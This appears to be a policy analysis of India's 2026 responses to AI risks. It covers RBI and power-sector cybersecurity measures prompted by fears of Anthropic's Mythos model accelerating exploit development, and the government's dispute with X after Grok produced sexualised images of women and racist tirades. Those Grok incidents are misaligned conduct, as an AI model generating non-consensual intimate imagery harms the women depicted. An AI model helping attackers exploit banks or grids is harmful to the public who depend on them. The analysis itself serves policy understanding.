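MeitY's countermeasures were modest, though. CERT-In, which also leads a response team for the financial sector, had held an international drill on AI-enabled attacks in October 2024. It had also helped launch a certificate for security professionals, tried out a product that identifies users by their behaviour, and published warnings about chatbots in May 2023 and deepfakes in November 2024. None of these measures set a deadline for banks to fix flaws. The list contains nothing after November 2024, so the reply was probably about a year old when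 Parliament received it.

Power sector officials had more to say about attacks on their own systems. The national grid operator warned of malware that could "adapt, evolve, and evade detection", and said attackers were choosing utilities because the effects could be so large. The power ministry described response teams, equipment tests and draft regulations. Officials in the sector had therefore already expressed concern about the kind of damage that Mint's official later had in mind.

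### The 23 April meeting

Finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman chaired the meeting with bank chiefs on 23 April together with Vaishnaw. ANI's *Sitharaman holds meeting with banks on emerging threats linked to AI models* (2026) lists the other officials who came, including M. Nagaraju, who heads the Department of Financial Services, and Sanjay Bahl, who heads CERT-In. The RBI and the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the country's main retail payment networks, also sent senior officials.

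Sitharaman praised the banks' work on cybersecurity but called the new threat unprecedented. According to News On AIR, she told banks to hire the best security specialists, take pre-emptive measures, and report anything suspicious to CERT-In immediately. She advised the Indian Banks' Association, the industry's trade body, to set up a joint mechanism for responding to attacks. She also wanted banks, CERT-In and other agencies to share warnings in real time.

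Sharing warnings is particularly useful when many banks run the same software. If one bank detects an attack and describes it quickly, the others can look for the same signs and block it before the software's maker has written a patch. They lose that chance if the first bank keeps the incident quiet to protect its reputation.

The official account of the meeting gives no deadline, technical standard or penalty for these requests. Banks still had reason to take them seriously, because the government is the majority owner of the public sector banks and the RBI attended the meeting. But the requests were loose enough that a bank could have hired one consultant and claimed to have complied.

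Officials also said that existing banking systems remained secure for now, Outlook Business reported. The threat could still be unprecedented, since a new threat may not have done any harm yet. But officials probably could not have known that the systems were secure, because no Indian authority had access to Mythos to test it on them. At most, officials knew that no serious attack had come to light.

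Surabhi reported on the day of the meeting that the finance ministry and the RBI had already been assessing Mythos, and that RBI officials were holding their own consultations. This helps explain how the RBI produced a detailed document four days later.

### What the RBI told banks to do

The RBI took five steps between April and July. The danger from a model like Mythos is that outsiders could use it to attack a bank's software, and the right-hand column shows how closely each step matches that danger.

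| Date in 2026 | RBI measure | Relation to the threat from Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April | Advisory to commercial banks on AI-accelerated cyber threats | Direct in part; most clauses cover banks' own use of AI |
| 1 June | Advisory on the same subject to non-bank payment operators | As above |
| Early June | Board-approved gap assessment and action plan, due by 30 June | Direct |
| 24 June | Draft guidance on the risks of models that financial firms use | Slight |
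| 31 July | Cybersecurity directions for banks | General; the draft seems to predate the 23 April meeting |

The advisory is the clearest response to the new threat. The consulting firm KPMG's clause-by-clause summary, *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026), divides it into two parts, with six clauses on attackers who use AI and thirteen on AI that the bank itself uses.

In the first part, the RBI asked banks to find and patch flaws faster in systems that are critical or exposed to the internet. Banks need to know what software they run to do this, so the RBI also wanted an up-to-date inventory and a "software bill of materials", a list of the components inside each program. Without that list, a bank may not realise that a newly discovered flaw in an obscure open-source component affects its payment system. When a bank decides to leave a flaw unpatched, someone has to approve and track the exception.

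The RBI also told banks to "assume breach", which means designing systems as if an attacker were already inside, and to adopt "zero trust", under which a network keeps checking users and devices even after letting them in. This is sensible advice against Mythos, which did best on simulated networks when it started inside and faced no defenders. Other clauses cover attack drills, faster incident response and training against deepfake impersonation.

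The thirteen clauses on banks' own AI require banks to classify their AI systems, keep logs, check outputs before relying on them, and treat an AI agent as a privileged user with no more access than it needs. These clauses would not affect an outsider attacking the bank with Mythos. They would matter mainly if the bank used such a model to search its own code.

The RBI probably did not write all nineteen clauses in the four days after the meeting. According to the Standing Committee, it had announced a committee on the responsible use of AI in finance in December 2024. The second half of the advisory covers similar ground. The RBI most likely combined its existing work on AI governance with newer material on fast attacks. If so, Mythos sped up the advisory as a whole and may have prompted its first part.

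### The June deadline

In early June the RBI gave banks and other regulated entities until 30 June to submit board-approved gap assessments on cyber risks from frontier AI, Nadkarni reports. A gap assessment compares what a firm does with what its regulator expects and lists the shortfalls. Firms also had to draw up a plan with deadlines for closing the gaps, Outlook Business reported, citing Business Standard.

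The newsletter All About Fintech links the deadline to the April advisory by name and says Mythos triggered it. The newsletter is a minor source, but the connection is plausible because the RBI was asking about frontier models and hacking within two months of the announcement, and no other model had caused comparable alarm among India's financial authorities.

Board approval changes who is responsible. Patching is normally a job for a bank's technical staff, who may struggle to get money for it or permission to take a system offline. Once directors have signed a document listing the bank's weaknesses, they can't easily claim after a breach that nobody told them. By 30 June, twelve weeks after Anthropic's announcement, a bank only needed to know what was wrong and have a plan, not to have fixed anything.

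On 5 June RBI deputy governor Swaminathan J. said the central bank was fully prepared for conventional and AI-related threats, Free Press Journal reported. He said the authorities had been following Mythos closely in government and in financial regulators' forums, and that the RBI would decide on further steps once India's access to the model became clearer. But the RBI was still waiting for banks to report their gaps, so it could not yet have known how well prepared they were.

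The results of an RBI survey came out on the day of the deadline. AI-enabled attacks "emerged as the most important near-term challenge" to banks' cybersecurity, Outlook Business reported. The survey found that financial institutions were good at testing their critical systems for vulnerabilities but needed to improve staff awareness and training. Such a survey measures concern and preparedness, not the number of attacks, and some of the concern may have reflected nearly three months of publicity about Mythos.

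The RBI also took a softer approach. According to The Mainstream's *RBI reviews AI cyber risks with banks amid rising security concerns*, banking executives said the RBI asked them in meetings about the safeguards around their AI agents and third-party models to learn how ready they were, not to issue immediate orders.

### How much faster patching helps

The RBI's request for faster patching makes sense only if attackers could have struck during the time it saves. A simple example with illustrative numbers shows when this is true.

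Suppose 40 banks use the same banking software, and its maker releases a patch for a serious flaw. Attackers start using the patch to build an exploit that day. If they need *D* days to build it and a bank needs *P* days to install the patch, the bank is exposed for *P* − *D* days, or not at all if it installs the patch before the exploit is ready.

| Situation | Days to build the exploit (*D*) | Days to patch (*P*) | Days exposed per bank | Total for 40 banks |
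|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled humans, slow patching | 25 | 30 | 5 | 200 |
| AI-assisted attackers, slow patching | 1 | 30 | 29 | 1,160 |
| AI-assisted attackers, patching time halved | 1 | 15 | 14 | 560 |
| AI-assisted attackers, fast patching | 1 | 5 | 4 | 160 |

In the first row, the exposure is short because the attackers are nearly as slow as the banks. When the attackers speed up, the exposure grows almost sixfold, even though the banks act as before. Anthropic's tests on Windows patches pointed to this speedup.

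The remedy also becomes more demanding as attackers get faster. A bank that cuts its patching time from 30 days to 15 removes its exposure to attackers who need 25 days, but is still exposed for 14 days to attackers who need one. To be slightly less exposed than it originally was to the slower attackers, it has to patch in about five days, so a promise to patch "faster" may not be enough. KPMG's summary of the RBI advisory gives no number of days, whereas CERT-In had asked for critical patches within 24 hours.

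Averages can hide the worst cases. If 36 of the 40 banks patch in five days and the other four take 30, the total exposure is 260 days, and those four banks account for 116 of them, or about 45%. An attacker needs to build the exploit only once and can then look for banks that have not patched, so a regulator gains a lot by finding the slowest ones. A compulsory gap assessment is well suited to that, provided the banks answer honestly.

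Quick patching helps much less against a zero-day. Suppose attackers find the flaw 60 days before the software's maker does, and the maker then takes 20 days to write a patch. A bank that takes another 30 days to install it has been exposed for 110 days. Cutting the bank's delay to five days still leaves 85 days of exposure, because 80 of them pass before the patch exists. The bank has to depend on detecting the attacker and limiting the damage, or on the maker finding the flaw first, possibly with the same kind of model.

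A bank may be exposed for a month without anyone attacking it, and an attacker who gets in may still fail to steal anything. The example supports faster patching for critical systems that outsiders can reach, which is roughly what the RBI emphasized, but it does not show that every patch is equally urgent.

### Rules with older roots

The two other RBI measures are weaker evidence of Mythos's influence. On 24 June the RBI published draft guidance on "model risk". In banking, a model can be any quantitative tool that informs a decision, such as a formula that scores loan applicants. The RBI wanted each firm to keep an inventory of its models and assess their risks individually and across the business, under a board-approved framework, according to Reuters' *RBI proposes guidelines for banks to manage AI risks* (2026).

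Nadkarni notes that the draft covered both models a bank had built and those bought from other companies, and applied to banks, non-bank lenders and credit information companies. She calls it a decisive step towards managing AI risk over a model's whole life. But a bank could follow the guidance perfectly and be no safer from an outsider with Mythos, because the guidance is about models that give the bank bad answers, such as a credit model that wrongly refuses loans.

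The directions of 31 July are more relevant because they deal with cybersecurity. The RBI issued separate versions for different kinds of institution, including one for commercial banks (Reserve Bank of India, 2026) and one for payments banks, which took effect at once. The Data Security Council of India (DSCI) lists the main duties in its brief for commercial banks. Boards must approve policies on IT, cybersecurity and business continuity, review them at least once a year, and set up an IT strategy committee. Banks must report cyber incidents to the RBI within six hours.

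The timing suggests that the RBI did not draw up these binding duties in response to Mythos, though they could look like the financial sector's strongest response to it. A draft of the commercial bank directions appears to have been online by 22 April, the day before the ministers met the banks. Its reference number belongs to the financial year that began on 1 April, so the RBI could have published it shortly after Anthropic's announcement. But the RBI could hardly have written a complete framework for governing banks' technology in the two weeks between the announcement and 22 April.

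The subject and structure of the RBI's final directions can be explained without Mythos. The directions open with the same chapters as the draft, on the role of the board and the governance of IT. Annual policy reviews and board committees are what one would expect from a regulator tidying up its rulebook, and CERT-In had required incident reports within six hours since 2022. Mythos might still have led the RBI to finish the directions sooner, or to add something about AI-assisted attacks between the draft and the final text.

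The RBI's measures suggest that Mythos mainly made the regulator act more urgently. The April advisory and the June deadline both came quickly and addressed fast attacks. The longer, more binding rules followed a path that the RBI had probably chosen earlier.

### Markets and payments

The Securities and Exchange Board of India had also begun work on AI before Mythos. In June 2025 it published a consultation paper on responsible AI use in securities markets, which stressed oversight and the ability to audit models, according to the Standing Committee. Like the RBI's model guidance, the paper covered financial firms' use of AI.

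The evidence on the securities regulator is weaker for 2026. Vajiram & Ravi's *AI and Financial Cybersecurity* (2026), a study guide for civil service candidates, says that the regulator and the RBI were overhauling their cybersecurity frameworks. The guide mentions incident reporting and "kill switches", which let a firm shut a system down quickly. It begins with deepfake voices that defeat identity checks and with increasingly complex scams, so fraud may have motivated the overhauls at least as much as software flaws did. It also says that several banks had suffered breaches in 2026, but these may not have involved Mythos or any other AI.

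Payments matter more for the spread of an attack. If one bank's systems fail, its own customers suffer, but a failure at NPCI could stop transfers between customers of many banks, so it made sense for NPCI to attend the April meeting. NPCI is also an authorised non-bank payment operator, the group that received the RBI's second advisory on 1 June, five weeks after the advisory to banks. The delay is a little odd if the RBI was mainly worried about an attack spreading, because a shared payment network would then have been one of the first places to protect.

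### Who guards the power grid

Several bodies under the Ministry of Power share responsibility for the cybersecurity of India's grid with CERT-In, and none has a role equivalent to the RBI's in finance. The state company Grid-India balances supply and demand from a national control centre and five regional ones. The Standing Committee was told that since October 2022 Grid-India has monitored the networks of all six from a security operations centre, where AI tools flag unusual behaviour by users or machines.

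The Central Electricity Authority (CEA) sets technical standards for the power sector, and its 2021 guidelines say every utility should appoint a chief information security officer, audit its systems regularly and divide its network into segments so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others. CSIRT-Power, a response team that extends CERT-In's work, has operated at the CEA since April 2023. Six smaller teams cover thermal power, hydropower, renewables, transmission, distribution and grid operation, and each must prepare a model crisis plan for its part of the industry.

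Enforcement was the weak point. The power ministry told the committee that the CEA was still finalising new regulations that would make the cybersecurity measures enforceable. The draft would require utilities to report incidents to CERT-In, test their systems for vulnerabilities and keep their patches up to date. The RBI placed similar duties on banks in 2026, but it could put them into force on the day it published them.

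Some of the sector's rules were already mandatory, but they addressed a different risk, that of compromised equipment. Since July 2020 the ministry has required imported power equipment to be tested in designated Indian laboratories for hidden malware and other weaknesses. Imports from countries that India considers sensitive also need government approval. The ministry cited these rules when members of the committee asked about Chinese smart meters. From January 2026 it also required suppliers to clear certain IT equipment through the Trusted Telecom Portal, which the National Security Council Secretariat runs.

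These controls target suppliers who have planted something in the equipment. A model like Mythos finds unintentional flaws, which are just as common in equipment from friendly countries. Laboratory tests may catch some of these flaws before installation. But they can't catch a flaw that nobody can find until a better model appears five years later, when the equipment is running in thousands of substations.

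The number of connected devices makes this harder. By September 2025 India had installed about 43.8 million consumer smart meters. The committee also asked what would happen if someone used a private rooftop solar installation to attack the grid. The ministry pointed to the clearance portal and the unfinished regulations, which would keep control of solar inverters within India. That would make some foreign interference harder, but it would not fix a flaw in an inverter's software.

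The ministry told the committee that AI could study behaviour to find zero-day vulnerabilities before attackers exploited them. This confuses detecting attacks with finding vulnerabilities. Software that watches for unusual behaviour may notice an attack that uses an unknown flaw, which is valuable, but it does not examine the code that contains the flaw. To find the flaw first, a utility would need a tool that examines code, as Mythos does.

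### Past intrusions and the pace of repair

Attackers were interested in India's power sector long before AI could help them much. In October 2019 the company that runs the Kudankulam nuclear plant confirmed that malware had infected an administrative computer, but said the plant's control systems were separate. In February 2021 the American security company Recorded Future reported that hackers linked to China had targeted ten organisations in the power sector, including four of the five regional control centres. In April 2022 it reported similar activity against at least seven state control centres near the disputed border in Ladakh.

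None of these incidents is known to have cut off anyone's electricity. Maharashtra state officials suspected sabotage after a blackout in Mumbai in October 2020, but the national power minister blamed human error. The incidents suggest that some capable groups already have a motive to attack the grid. A model like Mythos could help them work faster and let less skilled groups attempt something similar.

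Faster exploit development would increase a utility's exposure by a smaller proportion than a bank's. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a utility can patch a control system only during maintenance every 180 days. It is exposed for up to 155 days if attackers need 25 days to build an exploit, and for up to 179 days if they need one day. The extra 24 days are the same as in the bank example, but they add only about 15% because the utility's exposure was already long.

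Faster exploits change less for a utility like this than the headlines about Mythos implied. The system was already vulnerable for months at a time, and its safety depended on attackers being few or unable to reach it. AI weakens the first protection by reducing the skill and money an attack requires. The best remedy is then to strengthen the second by keeping control systems off networks that outsiders can reach, as the CEA's guidelines on segmentation and remote access already advised. A 24-hour patching deadline would achieve little, because the utility might have to interrupt the power supply to meet it.

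The power ministry's measures described here all predate Mythos, so they show that energy was already a concern before April 2026 but not whether the model changed anything in the sector. The official in Mint's report named finance and energy together. For finance, there is a dated series of steps from a ministers' meeting to an advisory and then a deadline, while the clearest official sign of concern about energy after the announcement is a brief mention in CERT-In's May guide.

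### The place of the AIGEG and the TPEC

Institutions that existed before 13 April handled the response in finance. The finance minister called in the banks. The RBI used its supervisory powers to send the advisories and set the deadline, and CERT-In gave technical advice. Neither News On AIR nor ANI mentions the AIGEG or the TPEC in its account of the April meeting. Vaishnaw, who chairs the AIGEG, attended, but both outlets describe him as the IT minister.

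This is partly because the two bodies were ten days old. The AIGEG also had no power to direct the RBI, and Swaminathan's remarks in June show that the financial regulators already had their own forums for discussing Mythos.

The government had attempted coordination before the AIGEG. According to the Standing Committee, it set up an Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee in April 2024. The committee's tasks included reviewing the laws that apply to AI, recommending amendments, and coordinating the response to gaps "with the benefit of multi-regulatory support". These tasks overlap heavily with those MeitY gave the AIGEG two years later. In June 2025 the government added another committee, under the Principal Scientific Adviser, to bring together the AI projects of different ministries. When an urgent problem arose in 2026, ministers and regulators dealt with it directly.

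The financial response dealt with only one sector, so it does not show that the AIGEG was unnecessary for protecting critical sectors. Policy Circle's *AI command centre can plug cyber governance gaps* describes an attack in which someone uses AI to disrupt a state's power grid, spread false information about the outage, target payment systems in the same area and impersonate officials. Neither the RBI nor the power ministry has authority over both the banks and the electricity company in this example, so somebody has to decide in advance which agency leads and who warns whom.

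Policy Circle argues that a central AI body would have to work "through these regulators, not above them". It also calls for binding protocols, because the agencies could not settle such questions during an attack. The AIGEG could commission these protocols, but a group of ministers' advisers and senior civil servants is poorly suited to running them day to day. By July, officials were planning a separate command centre under MeitY, which suggests they did not expect the AIGEG to handle emergencies.

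The AIGEG could add most in energy, because the power sector had weaker enforcement than finance and lacked an equally powerful regulator that could act alone. The National Security Council Secretariat, which has a seat on the group, also runs the portal that clears IT equipment for power companies, so it could tell the other members which suppliers the grid depends on. The AIGEG could then study whether the law lets the government make those suppliers fix flaws in equipment they have already sold. But the people who would have to carry out the repairs answer to the power ministry, which has no seat.

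## AI-generated content on social media

The IT ministry had much more direct power over explicit images on X than over the security of power stations. It writes the IT Rules that bind social media platforms, and it can threaten a platform that breaks them with the loss of legal protection. It made that threat to X in January 2026, three months before Anthropic announced Mythos, over sexual images from Grok, developed by Elon Musk's xAI. The official cited by Mint listed Grok first among the reasons for tighter oversight.

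### The Grok images

The dispute began with a Grok feature that could manipulate photographs other people had posted. MeitY summoned X's senior staff in India about it on 31 December 2025, according to Storyboard18's *India issues formal notice to X over alleged misuse of Grok AI* (2026). Officials feared that users would use the feature to shame and harass people, including politicians. X's staff demonstrated it, but the officials were not convinced and the meeting ended without a resolution.

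Over the next two days, complaints grew that users were making sexualised images of women without their consent. Priyanka Chaturvedi, an opposition member of Parliament, wrote to Vaishnaw on 1 January. She described men who used fake accounts to post women's photographs and then told Grok to "minimise their clothing". Others gave Grok similar instructions for pictures that women had posted of themselves.

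The next day, MeitY sent X's chief compliance officer in India a letter, which The Tribune's *MeitY writes to X over "misuse of Grok AI" for obscene content* quotes at length. The ministry ordered X to take down the unlawful images while preserving the evidence, punish the users responsible, and review how Grok processes prompts and handles images. X had 72 hours to report the steps it had taken. If it neglected its duties, it would lose its "safe harbour" under section 79 of the Information Technology Act, which exempts platforms from liability for what their users post.

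X argued that most of the objectionable content came from users' prompts and not from the AI acting independently. After getting an extension to 7 January, it told the ministry that it had blocked the content the government had flagged and would act against accounts that prompted Grok for such images. Officials called this inadequate and sent a second notice. Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns* explains that X had described how it would punish users but not how it would stop Grok from producing the images.

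*Elon Musk's X 'Admits' Mistake Over Grok Obscenity* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports, citing government sources, that X then blocked about 3,500 pieces of content and deleted more than 600 accounts. Officials also said the company had accepted its mistake. These claims all come from the government, and the figures count posts and users, so they don't show what Grok would still produce, which officials had asked about.

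X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, and xAI later blocked pictures of people in revealing clothing in places that restrict such content. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that still found explicit AI-generated content on Grok's platform.

The Indian government was considering legal action against Grok by 10 January, according to Storyboard18's *Govt likely to take legal action against Grok over objectionable AI-Generated images* (2026), but there is no sign that it sued. The US states of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk companies in November, according to Prokerala's *Two US states sue Musk companies over Grok sexual images* (2026).

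### The second controversy

The official mentioned two controversies over explicit content, but the Mint article that Communications Today reprinted doesn't name or date them. The January images are certainly one of them. MeitY's second notice dealt with the same images, so it would be odd to count it as the other controversy.

The best match by date is an episode in March. LatestLY's *Elon Musk's X, xAI Launch Investigation After Grok Chatbot Generates Racist Content* reported on 8 March that Grok had produced vulgar tirades against Hinduism and Islam, and false claims about British football disasters. An Indian official would have good reason to remember insults to the country's two largest religions, but "explicit" is an odd way to describe them, and LatestLY describes a response from the British government but none from India's.

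The ministry had earlier contacted X in March 2025 about Grok's abusive replies in Hindi, according to Telangana Today's *Indian IT Ministry examining issue of Grok using Hindi slang, abuses* (2025). But that was thirteen months before the Mint article, and the official was talking about recent developments. The official may also have counted the December dispute over edited photographs separately from the January one over sexualised images. The March 2026 episode seems the most likely, but only by a small margin. Whichever episode the official meant, it came before Anthropic announced Mythos.

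### The February rules

MeitY released draft amendments to the IT Rules in autumn 2025 and published the final version on 10 February 2026, which took effect ten days later. Takshashila Institution's *Meity’s yet another definitional stretch* (2025) criticised the draft on 28 October, two months before the ministry summoned X. The Grok images may have sped up the final rules, but the ministry was already writing them.

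The rules define synthetically generated information as computer-generated or computer-altered audio, images or video that show a person or event in a way viewers would probably take for real. The definition covers a convincing fake video of a minister resigning but not a cartoon of the minister. It also excludes text, however offensive, as the law firm Freshfields points out. The labelling duty would therefore have covered realistic pictures like those of January but not the tirades of March.

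Companies whose tools make synthetic content must try to prevent unlawful content and must mark the rest with a label or embedded data. According to Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, large platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means before publishing the upload, and attach a prominent label if it is synthetic. A label does not make unlawful content lawful, so a sexual deepfake of a real woman must be removed even if its maker declared it synthetic.

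The rules also shortened the time for removing content. The deadline depends on who asks.

| Who asks the platform to act | Content | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A court, by order | Any unlawful content | 3 hours |
| An authorised government officer, in a notice that gives reasons | Any unlawful content | 3 hours |
| Someone who complains | Nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or morphed images | 2 hours |
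| Someone who complains | Certain other prohibited content | 36 hours |
| Someone who complains | Other grievances | 7 days |

The three-hour limit replaced a 36-hour one and applies to all unlawful content, whether or not AI made it, according to Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026). Ordinary users can't invoke it, so the two-hour limit mattered more for the women in the Grok images, who could use it without waiting for an official or a judge.

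StartupTalky wrote in April that the government had proposed revising "Section 87 of the IT Act" to hold companies such as Google, Meta and X to stricter deadlines. Section 87 lets the government make rules under the Act, so the proposal was probably for another change to the IT Rules, which would not need a new act of Parliament. It seems not to have been adopted by the summer, since Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Mulls Separate AI Regulation* (2026) listed only the February rules when it described the platforms' obligations on 3 July.

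### Objections to the rules

Takshashila Institution complained that the draft's definition was too broad, a fault it found in many of MeitY's drafts. The ministry narrowed the definition somewhat in the final text, which covers only sound and pictures rather than "information" in general, and exempts certain categories. The draft also required a label covering at least 10% of an image, which Sinha (2026) mistook for settled law in *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy*. The final rules instead require a "clear and prominent" label.

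The three-hour deadline drew more lasting objections. Chambers and Partners' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* raised concerns about due process, free expression and whether platforms could comply. A government officer can trigger the deadline without going to a judge, and three hours leaves a platform little time to contest the notice.

On 18 March, MeitY issued a confidential order to block Dr Nimo Yadav, a satirical account on X, partly for portraying the prime minister "in bad taste", according to The Wire's *Satirist Dr Nimo Yadav's Account Blocked on Orders of MeitY*. Khandekar (2026) reported a broader crackdown in *India cracks down on satirists*, published two days before the ministry founded the AIGEG. Blocking an account differs from ordering the removal of a deepfake, but critics worried about free expression could fairly doubt that a ministry willing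 to block a satirist would use its three-hour takedown power sparingly.

The government's main safeguard is that the officer must give reasons. In a written reply to Parliament on 5 August, L. Murugan, a junior minister for information and broadcasting, defended the rules as a way to hold platforms accountable for harms from deepfakes and other synthetic content (Prokerala, *Govt to ensure internet remains free from obscene content, deepfakes*, 2026). That explains why the government wants the power, but it doesn't answer critics who asked who would check its use.

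Platforms also had only ten days to prepare for the new duties, and checking users' declarations is difficult. Suppose users declare a million uploads to be genuine, but 10,000 of them are synthetic. A detector that catches 90% of the synthetic uploads and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones would flag 9,000 synthetic uploads and 19,800 genuine ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged uploads would be genuine. The rules require only "reasonable and appropriate" measures, but a platform can't be sure in advance what an official will consider reasonable.

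The threat of losing safe harbour makes it commercially sensible for platforms to delete posts whenever they are in doubt. MeitY clarified that a platform does not lose this protection by removing content in compliance with the rules, even with automated tools. A platform therefore risks little by deleting a lawful post under the rules, but could face prosecution for leaving an unlawful one up.

But deleting too much also has political risks. In July, MeitY summoned two senior Meta executives, Joel Kaplan and Adam Mosseri, hours after the company allegedly restricted one of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's videos on Instagram, according to Hindustan Times' *Non-compliance of IT rules, generated content* (2026).

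The Grok images raised a further difficulty, since safe harbour protects a platform from liability for other people's content, but X's own chatbot had made these images. The senior advocate N. S. Nappinai told Mint in January that intermediary status gives no blanket immunity and that the case could set an important precedent. The government seems never to have brought the court case needed to set one.

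In *Centre mulls policy to tackle child pornography, deepfake nudes*, Mohanty (2026) reported that the Supreme Court in October called the existing mechanism inadequate and said that delays in taking down such content prolonged victims' trauma. The government told the court it was considering a new policy. The judges' criticism is compatible with the objection that three hours is too short, because a platform can take down one post in haste, perhaps wrongly, while copies of another spread for weeks because nobody has reported them.

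### Two different problems

The Grok images and Mythos call for different remedies and for different parts of the mandates that MeitY wrote in April.

| | Explicit AI content | Hacking with a model like Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by April 2026 | Already done, to identifiable women | Feared, with no known attack in India |
| Evidence | Posts that anyone could see | Technical tests by Anthropic and AISI |
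| Who has to act | Platforms | Model developers, software makers, banks and utilities |
| Remedies | Removal, labels, limits on what a chatbot will produce | Faster patching, stronger networks, access for defenders |
| Most relevant AIGEG tasks | Guidelines on complying with local laws; legal amendments | Study of emerging risks; coordination with regulators |
| Most relevant TPEC tasks | Identifying regulatory gaps | Briefings on new capabilities; advice on diplomacy |

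People complain when they can see the harm. Chaturvedi could describe the images to a minister in a paragraph, and a court can act for one victim. Nadkarni reports that on 2 July the Madras High Court told police to promptly investigate the circulation of morphed images of an Indian woman living in Singapore. Mythos had no such victims in India, so a minister had to rely on experts to judge the danger.

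Platforms and developers overlap more than the table shows, because Musk's companies ran both X and Grok. When MeitY told X to review Grok's prompt processing and safeguards, it was making demands about the design of an AI model, which went further than anything it is known to have demanded of Anthropic in April. The ministry could do this because X had millions of Indian users, a compliance officer in the country and a legal exemption to lose. An official worried only about Grok might therefore still have wanted rules for AI developers, so such rules would not by themselves be evidence of Mythos's influence.

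An inter-ministerial group is more useful against hacking than against explicit images. MeitY can address explicit images by rewriting the IT Rules itself, and its minister, Vaishnaw, was also the minister for information and broadcasting. Protecting banks and power companies requires the cooperation of other ministries and independent regulators. For that reason, Mythos seems a better explanation than Grok for why the ministry created the AIGEG, although it left out the regulators it would have needed.

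### Whether Grok explains April better

AI-generated content has been a reason for regulation for longer than Mythos has. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the withdrawn advisory of March 2024 had already told companies to prevent the spread of deepfakes. In January 2026, Sinha called deepfakes the one AI issue that the government had been keen to regulate despite its hands-off approach. The binding February rules also came before Mythos. Grok and the deepfakes before it explain more of officials' declining faith in voluntary guidelines than Mythos does, since the model was only a few weeks old.

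They explain the date much less well. MeitY founded the two bodies 101 days after its letter to X, when the worst of the scandal was over and the new rules were already in force. If Grok had been the reason, the ministry would more likely have set them up in January or February. The scandal had not led to a bill either. The legal guide Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), updated on 21 May, lists the amended IT Rules as India's response to deepfakes and says that no AI-specific legislation was proposed at the time.

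The March tirades came 36 days before the memoranda and Mythos six days before. This timing only slightly favours Mythos as the explanation for the memoranda, because AI controversies were frequent. If one big enough for an official to cite arrives at random about once a month, the chance of at least one in the six days before any given date is about 18%, and the chance of at least one in the 36 days before it is about 70%.

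The record of incidents does show that Mythos did not start India's move towards binding rules on AI content. It also shows that MeitY could respond quickly to a particular event. MeitY sent its letter to X a day after Chaturvedi's complaint and described the images that had prompted it.

But the record can't show how much each incident influenced the people who made the decision. The official cited by Mint was looking back from late April and had good reason to choose examples that readers would recognise. Grok and Mythos were both famous by then, but few readers would have heard of the Economic Survey's proposal for an AI Economic Council.

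## The move towards an AI law, June to December 2026

Eight weeks after founding the AIGEG and the TPEC, Ashwini Vaishnaw told the news agency PTI that India needed a new law for AI. Asked whether the government would write a dedicated law or keep amending the Information Technology Act, he said "there is a requirement for a new law" because the world had changed so much since Parliament passed the Act in 2000. Rediff's reprint of the interview, *India May Need New Legal Framework For AI, Says Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026), dates it to 9 June, although Nadkarni later gave 11 June. Both dates are before the American order that shut off Mythos 5.

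The Act's age does not explain the timing well, since the Act was just as outdated when the government was defending it in December 2025. Vaishnaw did not name any AI model or any sector at risk. The article mentions deepfakes only in background that PTI added. Mythos would have been an easy example that week, because Anthropic had just admitted the first Indian organisations to Project Glasswing and an RBI deputy governor had discussed the model in public. But Vaishnaw was giving a short answer to a general question, and may have left out some of his reasons.

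### How large a change it was

The government had never ruled out a law. In December 2024 Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that the government was "open to the idea" but that a law would need a lot of consensus, according to The Pioneer's *Modi Govt believes in democratising technology* (2024). Around the release of the November 2025 guidelines, S. Krishnan told Aryan that innovation was the priority, but that if legislation was needed "the government will not be found wanting". In the second half of March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar called it "necessary to enact laws" against threats such as bias, misinformation and deepfakes. But the laws listed in its article, *Laws to Mitigate the Risks of AI* (2026), included the IT Act and the criminal code, so it was probably defending existing legislation.

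By June, Vaishnaw thought the need for a law had arrived. The guidelines' action plan, as India TV summarised it, was to suggest legal amendments in the short term, amend the relevant laws in the medium term, and write new ones only in the long term. The minister was talking about the long-term step after seven months. That looks like acceleration, although the plan had no dates and he did not explain the hurry.

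### Krishnan's "new threats"

Krishnan came closer to an explanation on 3 July, at a cybersecurity event in Delhi. He said India had dealt with its initial concerns about AI by making new rules under existing laws, but "we may need to make a new law". *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) gives deepfakes and labour issues as examples of those initial concerns. On that account, the reason for a new law was new threats that had emerged as the technology developed, rather than deepfakes. Mythos fits that description well, but Kumar does not quote Krishnan naming any specific threat.

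Deccan Chronicle gave the same remarks almost the opposite emphasis, describing them in its own words as a move to deal with online fraud, deepfakes and synthetic content. The Pioneer, like Kumar, reported that Krishnan thought existing law had been adequate for dealing with deepfakes so far, so Kumar's version is more likely to be right.

Krishnan discussed two cybersecurity cases that day that did not depend on advanced AI such as Mythos. He said the government had asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese apps that people had used to disable battery-powered vehicles remotely. The request followed videos of stranded e-rickshaws. He also confirmed an investigation into an alleged data breach at Tata Electronics, which reportedly exposed details of an unreleased iPhone.

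Krishnan gave no timetable for a law and said only that his ministry could prepare a draft. According to Nadkarni, Krishnan said on 9 July that the government would begin drafting and hold discussions with stakeholders.

### What Parliament asked

In the parliamentary session that opened on 20 July, the MP Manish Tewari asked whether chatbots and other generative AI services count as "intermediaries", which would entitle them to the same safe harbour as platforms such as X. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, replied that the answer depended on the service, what the AI system did, and which provisions applied.

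His answer leaves a company unsure whether it is liable for what its chatbot produces, and a victim unsure whom to sue. Grok's images had exposed this problem in January, and it would exist even if no AI model could hack.

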